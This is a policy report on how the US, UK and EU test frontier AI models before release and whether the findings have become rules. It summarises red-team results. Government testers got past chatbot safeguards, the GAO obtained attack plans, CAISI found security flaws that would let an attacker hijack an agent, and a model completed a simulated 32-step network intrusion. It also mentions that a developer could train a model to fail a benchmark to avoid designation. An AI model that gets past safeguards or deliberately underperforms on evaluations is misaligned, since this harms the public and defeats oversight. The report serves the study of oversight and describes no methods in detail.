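| Power to change the rule | The FCA for its own rules; the Treasury, with Parliament's control, for securities law | The FDA for guidance; Congress for statutes | Mostly legislatures; regulators can write guidance | The FAA | The FAA, after White House review |
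| General rule that followed | No permanent rule traced to a test | The FDA withdrew its 2008 guidance in 2020 | Congress authorised change control plans, but not because of Precertification | The FAA proposed cybersecurity standards in 2024 | The FAA proposed Part 108 in 2025; the pilot's influence is hard to trace |

The diabetes guidance is the clearest case of test results leading a regulator to change a general requirement. The FAA's cybersecurity standards, which grew out of special conditions, come fairly close. In both fields, companies could not sell their products without testing them, the regulator saw detailed data, different companies had to answer similar questions, and the regulator could act on the answers itself. Relief from rules appears to matter less than these features, since financial regulators offered far more of it but it led to fewer new rules.

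The power to change the rule was not enough by itself. The Treasury had that power for securities law, but for nearly two years it had no live platform in its sandbox to learn from.

Five fields are too few to identify which feature explains why testing led to a general rule in some fields and not others. Suppose it did so in two of them, and each of the seven features in the table was present in two fields chosen at random. There are ten ways to choose two fields from five, so each feature would have a one-in-ten chance of matching the outcome perfectly. The chance that at least one of the seven would match is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%.

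The fields also differ in ways the table leaves out. Regulators have tested drugs and aircraft for decades longer than they have run sandboxes, so they have had more time to revise the drug and aircraft rules. Disasters may explain both the compulsory testing and the new rules, since they make legislators willing to demand data and regulators willing to act on it. A more informative study would compare many schemes within one field, some with compulsory access and some without, and trace which findings each regulator used.

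## What access do governments have to frontier models before release?

The American and British governments can test some frontier models before release, but only if the developers agree. The European Union can compel developers to give EU evaluators access to a model, but mainly once it is on the market. The FDA and the FAA have more power, since the products they regulate can't be sold without their approval.

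### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models from both companies before and after public release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the agreements as not legally binding, so either company could have withheld a model from the institute without breaking the law.

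The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI action plan. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies, not including Meta.

The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the new agreements from its website within a week, Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen found, and did not explain why. NIST had also emailed the news to subscribers, so the removal did little to hide the agreements.

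Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A released model will usually refuse if a customer asks it to break into a hospital's computers. Testers who got the same refusals would learn something about the safeguards, but not how much the model could help an attacker who got around them. Testing a version with reduced or no safeguards shows what the model can do, but to estimate the risk to the public, testers also have to find out how hard it is to get past the safeguards on the release version.

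The May agreements also support testing in classified environments. To check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, testers need to know which answers are correct, and some of those answers are secret. Experts from other agencies give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes, and evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. This gives CAISI expertise that it would struggle to maintain alone. But officials can't easily cite classified results to support a rule.

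By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST doesn't say how many were done before release, and the total appears to include evaluations of models already available.

### CAISI's budget and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That implies about $80 million for AISI. If CAISI's budget was $10 million a year throughout the 20 months between its first agreements and the May announcement, it could have spent an average of at most about $400,000 on each of its 40 or so evaluations.

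CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director and lost the job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. In the autumn the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

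FedScoop reports in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. The executive branch created it and can largely decide what it does. In November 2026 two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

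Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would not make up for lost independence if the findings are supposed to justify a rule. Courts and legislators would have to trust that CAISI had reported what it found, and they would have little means of checking because it has stopped publishing its research.

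### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several departments 60 days to set up a second route to early access. The Treasury shares the lead with the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. These agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, and the order doesn't mention CAISI by name.

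The White House text describes a procedure with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
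4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could have access from 1 September, because the order counts the 30 days back from the first release. Testers would therefore have up to a month before the banks and power companies used the model, and the public would get it a month after that.

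The order gives the agencies no power to stop anything, whereas the FDA can use its own 30 days to put a drug trial on hold. Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer may also skip the whole procedure.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the government could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model are too narrow, or the review is too short. The briefing also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in government systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

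The benchmark is kept secret for a good reason: a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and so avoid designation. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the benchmark measures hacking ability well or whether the threshold is sensible. If Congress later attached legal duties to the same threshold, it would have difficulty explaining the choice to the companies affected.

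### Access for cyber defence

The order's stated aims are to promote innovation, strengthen government and private computer systems against attack, and protect American technology from theft. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers exploit them and defenders fix them, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic had already acted on this idea in April 2026, when it announced early access to its Mythos model for selected partners before wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

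Other parts of the order serve the same purpose. One directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Another creates a clearinghouse to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

Product evidence is enough for these purposes, because officials need to know only whether a particular model is unusually good at hacking and which partners could use it.

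The order doesn't require anyone to gather evidence for a general rule. It requires no report to Congress on what the tests imply for the law, whereas the British Treasury must report to Parliament on its securities sandbox. The binding directives it tells CISA to issue concern the security of the government's civilian systems and place no duties on AI developers. Officials may still use what they learn when they advise on legislation, though outsiders would find it hard to trace that influence.

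### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed technology companies on it three days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to resemble evaluations already under way, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that draws on Axios reporting, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Presumably these three companies had seen an earlier version but not the final one.

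The White House declined to publish the framework. The criteria for covered models and the methods for assessing cyber capabilities were to go only to developers and researchers who need them. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text. The White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its early discussions. Without the criteria, these developers can't tell whether their next models are likely to be covered, and they may have to decide whether to take part without knowing what that involves. Larger competitors that attended the briefing can plan their releases around the procedure.

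CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September and that the government has no duty to publish the results or name the companies that take part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company submitted its GPT-6 Astra model, but the public knows this only because he chose to disclose it.

There is much less reason to keep the framework secret than the benchmark. Knowing how long testers keep a model, who may use it and how they must protect the developer's secrets would hardly help anyone cheat on a hacking test. Publishing these terms would help outsiders judge how much weight to give the results.

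### Has access become approval?

Some officials considered a system closer to the FDA's. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the administration had to walk back remarks by Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, about reviewing AI models somewhat as the FDA reviews drugs. A few days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring government approval. The June order stated that section 3 created no licensing requirement.

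Ten days after the president signed it, the government still stopped access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said export controls had forced it to halt access on 12 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad, and American law can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Bloomberg reported that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A company that doesn't know each user's nationality may have no practical way to comply except to cut off everyone.

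The order's ban on licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves intact the powers that other laws give to government departments, so the government can stop a model if it finds a suitable power in one of those laws, even if none was written with frontier models in mind. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who was proposing a law to give the government clearer power to intervene, called the use of export law embarrassing.

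Lieu described the episode as holding back the models' public release, but the Congressional Research Service wrote that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic's account also implies that people were already using the two models. Anthropic knows best when its customers had access, so this was probably a withdrawal rather than a delayed launch. The episode shows that the government can stop a frontier model, but not that a government test before release led it to do so.

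There is no well-documented case of an American developer postponing a launch at the government's request because of such a test, but this is fairly weak evidence that it has never happened. After June, every developer had reason to think the government might use export controls if it disliked what its testers found. A developer could respond to an official's private concern by waiting a few weeks, and neither side would have to disclose the conversation.

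Informal approval of this kind would provide poor evidence for rules. The FDA could learn from its trials of diabetes drugs because every maker had to meet the same published limits. If officials persuade one developer to delay a release and let another go ahead, without publishing a standard or their reasons, nobody can use the two decisions to work out what a general rule should require.

### Britain's institute and the American request

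The British government founded AISI in 2023, and developers have voluntarily given it access to models since then. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in 2024, as Jackson notes. No British law requires a developer to submit a model or to wait for test results.

AISI does not test every important model. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had not had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. He wrote that its relationships with developers let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

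Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

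Anthropic appears to have complied. It said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model to AISI. The official's claim about every new model is consistent with AISI's test of Astra if American agencies tested Astra first.

The British government did not deny the reports. It replied that AISI continued to work closely with the American government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that "no country can tackle" the risks alone.

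The American government had a reasonable security argument. Each additional organisation with access to a powerful hacking model is another place someone could steal it from, and a version without safeguards would be especially valuable to a thief. But AISI and CAISI had worked together since 2024, and AISI had a much larger budget. If AISI has to wait for American testers to finish, it may have too little time before release to do work that CAISI can't afford.

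On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House did not immediately comment, but Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that his government had been working with Washington to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

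Bloomberg first described the American policy as a request and later as a requirement for White House approval. The difference may not matter much to a company that needs the same government's permission to sell abroad. In this case, early access came close to approval, but the White House controlled a foreign government's test, not the public release.

Even a few missing models can make AISI's results much less useful for writing rules. Suppose ten frontier models come out in a year and AISI tests nine of them, but the tenth is by far the best at hacking. AISI would still be roughly right about the average model, but it would greatly underestimate the greatest danger, which a law on dangerous capabilities would have to address.

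### The European Union's evaluation power

Axios reported that in May 2026 European governments were also asking for access to models such as Mythos for their own security tests. The European Commission has since gained a legal power to evaluate models. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

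The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will, which may be before release. The developer must also run its own evaluations of the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

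Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also do this to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code. Each request must give a reason and a deadline.

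A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

This is a stronger power than either CAISI or AISI has, but it doesn't give the Commission a general right to test models before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised to send the Commission a report on a model's risks around the time of its release. The Commission sees the developer's own test results, as the FDA does with a new drug, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a decision before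 releasing the model.

An evaluation under Article 92 would mostly produce product evidence, but the Commission also has some power over the general rules. It can change the computing threshold and add other criteria for systemic risk without a new Act. If it found the same dangerous ability in several models below the threshold, it could use those findings to lower the threshold. CAISI and AISI, by contrast, would have to persuade another part of government to act.

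| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements and a voluntary framework under an executive order | Voluntary arrangements | The AI Act |
| Access | Models from five companies under CAISI's agreements, often with reduced safeguards | Selected models that developers agree to share | Documents, the model and its source code, on demand |
| Time | Before and after release; under the order, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before and after release, with no legal minimum | Mainly after release, by a deadline in each request |
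| Publication | No general duty to publish results; framework unpublished on 10 September 2026 | No legal duty; AISI publishes some results | No general duty; the Act protects trade secrets |
| Power to stop a release | None under the order, but the government has used export controls to suspend access | None for AISI | Restriction or withdrawal once a model is on the market |

The Commission's power may come too late for some of the worst risks. Someone could use a model to attack an electricity company on the day the model is released, before the Commission had asked for access. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, anyone can copy them, and the Commission has no practical way to recall the copies. American and British testers can discover before release that a model is capable of such an attack, but their agreements don't oblige the developer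 to wait while anyone decides what to do.

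## What have government tests found, and has any rule used the findings?

Government testers have found faults that developers then fixed, and have seen a model complete a long simulated cyberattack by itself. Politicians have used such findings to argue for new laws, but no binding rule for frontier AI developers is known to be based on a government test.

### The joint tests of late 2024

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release. They gave the models tasks in biology, hacking and software development, and compared the scores with those of earlier models. In a typical hacking task, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or deciphering a message, so nobody had to judge whether it had succeeded.

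The American institute used the same 40 public hacking challenges for both models. Sonnet solved 13 of them, one fewer than the best earlier model, and o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. The British institute used a different set, most of it private, on which o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges and the best comparison model solved 46%. Which model scored higher therefore depended on the choice of tasks. That choice would matter to a company if a law applied only to models above a certain score.

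The American institute also got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. Both joint reports called their findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources, and neither declared a model safe. The institutes published the reports only after the models were on sale, and the reports do not mention any fix or rule that followed. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are mainly of historical interest.

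### Faults that developers repaired

CAISI's work in 2025 had more visible effects. In July it got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

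CAISI and AISI also looked for weaknesses in the filters that Anthropic uses to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. They found several, and Anthropic fixed them. In one case it redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have fixed only the reported weakness.

Findings can lead to repairs this quickly because the developer receives them directly, can act on them and usually wants to. Nobody has to assemble a public record first. But CAISI's public account described only one such agent, so this is evidence about one product. A quick repair also makes the finding harder to check, because outsiders can no longer repeat the demonstration on the product that customers use.

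### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI tests AI models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range represents a company's network and requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May a newer version of Mythos finished in six of ten attempts.

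The difference between the two versions could be due to chance. If they were equally capable and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, their results would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The first version succeeded in three of ten runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, so the test also gives only a rough idea of how reliable that version was. The test does show that the model could do the task at all, though even one success would have shown this.

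The range had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company, only that small and poorly defended networks were at risk. It advised organisations to install security updates promptly, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. These precautions make sense even if the true success rate is 10%, because they also help against human attackers. A law restricting models that can finish the range would need more support, including evidence of how often success on the range corresponds to success on a real network.

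### A test without the developers' help

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026. It chose Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT because they were widely used. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that investigators used the consumer versions then available, including Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The investigators needed no agreement with the developers and faced the same safeguards as any other customer, whereas CAISI often receives models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

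MeriTalk (2026), an outlet that covers government technology, reports that investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots blocked some requests, and some of the investigators' accounts were suspended. Even so, the investigators got past every chatbot's safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. After research, surveillance and consultations with experts, the GAO concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable.

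Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the chatbots. The GAO agreed. The investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience to complete the plans, and OpenAI asked which details came from each source. The GAO referred OpenAI to the description of the methods and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that someone could use in an attack.

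To answer OpenAI's question about marginal risk, the GAO would have needed a second team to plan the same attacks without a chatbot. The test provides better evidence about safeguards. Determined investigators got past them on all four chatbots, which are a tiny sample of all chatbots but serve a large share of the public. An ordinary user might take much longer, and the GAO acknowledged that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

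The GAO dated its report 16 October and published it on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested it, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. She promised an early hearing and, according to Homeland Security News Wire, raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. The report may help a bill pass, but it would be one of many arguments.

### Has any of this become law?

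CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report from October 2026, notes that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law. Some binding rules exist elsewhere, but none appears to depend on a particular government test. The European Union adopted its AI Act before the first joint test. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and California passed its law in 2025, before AISI tested Mythos and the GAO tested the four chatbots. These state laws need less evidence because they are mostly process rules, mainly about what developers must disclose.

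The White House has gone a little further, though less formally. Its Super Intelligence Force set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline may change what companies do, but it is not a regulation backed by a published record.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the American system for vetting models "has little influence over real outcomes". That seems too harsh, since some tests led to repairs, but it fairly describes the tests' influence on rules.

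### How far did Mythos lead to the executive order?

Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary route to early access, is the most important government action that followed one of these findings. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Before then, officials in his administration had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and focused on overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in policy discussion to the announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities. In early May, Axios also called the new testing agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

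The order's contents fit this explanation. Its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, although CAISI and AISI also test whether models can help with biological weapons. Its plan for trusted partners closely resembles Anthropic's early release of Mythos. Without Mythos, the administration would probably have acted later or issued a different order.

It is harder to tell whether AISI's test made any difference, because its result came out the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos and made its own claims about the model. Officials who believed those claims had no need to wait for AISI's result. Others may have suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the model's power, and an independent result could have convinced them. AISI is also a British body, and American officials had their own agencies to ask.

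Even if the test persuaded the White House to act, it does not explain the terms of the order. Officials for and against a licensing requirement could both cite the three successful attempts. The result does not imply that the government should have 30 days with a model, or that the NSA's director should decide which models to cover. The order also places no duty on developers, so it is not a binding rule based on a test, however much concern about Mythos influenced it.

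### What courts expect an agency to disclose

An American agency that wanted to base a rule on such tests would face a legal problem. It must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, but people can't comment usefully on a test if they don't know how the agency ran it.

The leading case is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1973. The Environmental Protection Agency had limited the dust that new cement plants could emit, relying partly on tests at existing plants. It released the details of those tests only after issuing the rule, and it did not adequately answer manufacturers' criticisms of the methods. The court sent the rule back, holding that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency".

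In 2008 the same court applied this principle to the Federal Communications Commission, which had published its staff's technical studies with some passages blacked out. The court required the commission to disclose those passages in the studies it had relied on. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, doubted that the statute on rule-making supports the *Portland Cement* requirement. The Supreme Court could therefore relax the requirement one day, but an agency would take a risk by assuming that it will.

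Suppose a regulator proposed banning the release of any model that completes AISI's 32-step range in more than half of its attempts. Developers would ask how the network was built, how much computing power the model could use and whether real companies have similar weaknesses. If the answers were classified, developers could not challenge the limit properly, and a court might strike down even a sensible limit.

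The statute exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function from the normal comment procedure. A limit on exporting models might qualify, but the exemption would be much harder to justify for a safety rule covering everything that American developers release. Agencies can also protect some trade secrets, but that does not help much if the secret is the main reason for the rule.

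Congress has more freedom than agencies to act on secret evidence, because a statute does not need a rule-making record. In 2024, members received classified briefings on TikTok before they voted to force its sale or ban it. The government also offered classified evidence in court, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on the public record alone. So a legislature can act on a secret test, but public evidence still helps if someone challenges the law.

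### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026, officials reportedly directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources in the original Wall Street Journal report by Amrith Ramkumar, published on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order.

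Later accounts repeat the report of a halt but may not confirm it independently. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked two White House officials in a letter on 26 June to let CAISI keep publishing. The letter cites the Journal (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). Transformer treats the halt as established. The pause in publishing CAISI's research was still in place in November, even though the administration had finished the voluntary framework by then.

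Budd cites CAISI's September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how its reports were useful. The first described serious security weaknesses, so businesses could avoid the models or take precautions. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so outside researchers could repeat the tests and look for errors. An agency could cite such evidence in a rule-making record much more easily than a classified result from an unreleased model.

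IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the administration's framework for reviewing models. If it wins, outsiders will be able to see the review procedure, but they are unlikely to see the cyber benchmark, since the Act exempts properly classified information.

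### The case for secrecy

Budd accepts much of the administration's concern. He mentions the theft of American technology and foreign governments' attempts to corrupt the data or instructions that AI systems use. He asks only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible". A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker choose which model to steal and how to use it. If testers use the NSA's knowledge of unpatched software flaws to write their questions, the questions are also dangerous to publish.

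Secrecy can also help testers get access. Access is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing public report may withhold its next model from testers. A law could solve this by making access compulsory.

As a compromise, the GAO published its conclusions and a general account of its methods but withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot had produced which plan. This lets the public learn that the safeguards failed without showing anyone how to get past them. It might not satisfy a court in a dispute over a rule, because a developer would need the missing details to challenge the test. An agency might do better to base the rule on a public set of tests and keep a second set secret to check that developers have not just trained their models to do well on the public one.

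### Independent assessors

Officials could also let trusted outsiders examine the secret tests. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu published by the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the executive order for giving the NSA's director a role in both setting the standard for covered models and deciding which models meet it. Only a small group of agencies could notice if the benchmark measured the wrong thing.

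Liu wants the Defense Department to designate some federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres are nonprofit organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of AI or cybersecurity work. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

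The proposal would add time and cost to a review that can last at most 30 days. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have government contracts. But those contracts would also leave the centres much less independent of the government than of the developers, since an assessor that relies on the Defense Department for income may hesitate to tell the NSA, part of that department, that its benchmark is poor.

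Assessors with security clearances could find mistakes that a classified procedure would otherwise hide, and they could state publicly whether they thought the benchmark was sound. Their review would make a secret test more trustworthy, though developers and other researchers would still have to rely on the assessors' judgment. It would not put the test's data into a rule-making record.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This would be easier, because a hospital or bank can prove it meets the criteria without seeing the benchmark.

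The government's capacity to test models may be a more immediate problem. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut the staff of CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the benchmark, by a third and forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement for government assessment before release can only be as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

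### Four bills

Four proposals in Congress would make testing compulsory in some form. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the oldest, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Hashim and colleagues compare the other three, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

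| Proposal | Who tests | Who may block a model | What the government learns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | The law itself bars release by a developer that does not comply with the testing programme | Test results and material from developers, which the department uses to advise Congress | Introduced in 2025; not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, by refusing approval | The verifiers' assessments | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff by early December 2026 |
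| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | The evaluators' own findings | Discussion draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, under powers in the bill | Under the original version, audits, risk plans and incident reports | Summary published on 19 November 2026; no bill text by 26 November |

The Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to using tests as evidence for later rules. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to take part in the testing, and the Energy Department would use what it learned to recommend permanent oversight to Congress. This resembles the British Treasury's duty to report on its securities sandbox. But the department could not adopt the permanent rules itself, and Congress might ignore its advice.

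The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system much like the FDA's for drugs, requiring approval before any advanced model could be sold. The system would produce many decisions on individual models, but these would provide evidence for general rules only if verifiers had to ask every developer similar questions, as the FDA did with diabetes drugs.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, and models would have to meet government standards. Officials would therefore see the evidence first-hand and could change the standards in response. Of the four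 arrangements, this one has the best chance of turning findings into rules, provided officials can disclose enough of their data for the rules to survive a court challenge.

The draft would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The tests described above would be little help in setting limits on the speed of progress, because they measured what a finished model or product could do. Setting such limits requires evidence that faster progress makes accidents more likely or leaves too little time to prevent them.

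The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The sponsors' announcement, on Capitol Releases, presented it as a single national standard with more duties for larger developers. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the revised version would keep state laws that protect people better and override weaker ones, whereas the original would have stopped states from adding new duties on the same subjects. It is the least prescriptive of the three newer proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

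Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and campaigns for the idea of licensed verifiers, defends this flexibility. The original bill requires developers to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately but lets competing verifiers improve their methods. The government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. A testing method written into law might well be out of date within a year. But if each verifier uses its own method, a regulator will struggle to combine their results, as the FCA did with firms that each chose their own test. The regulator could require a common set of tests and let verifiers add others.

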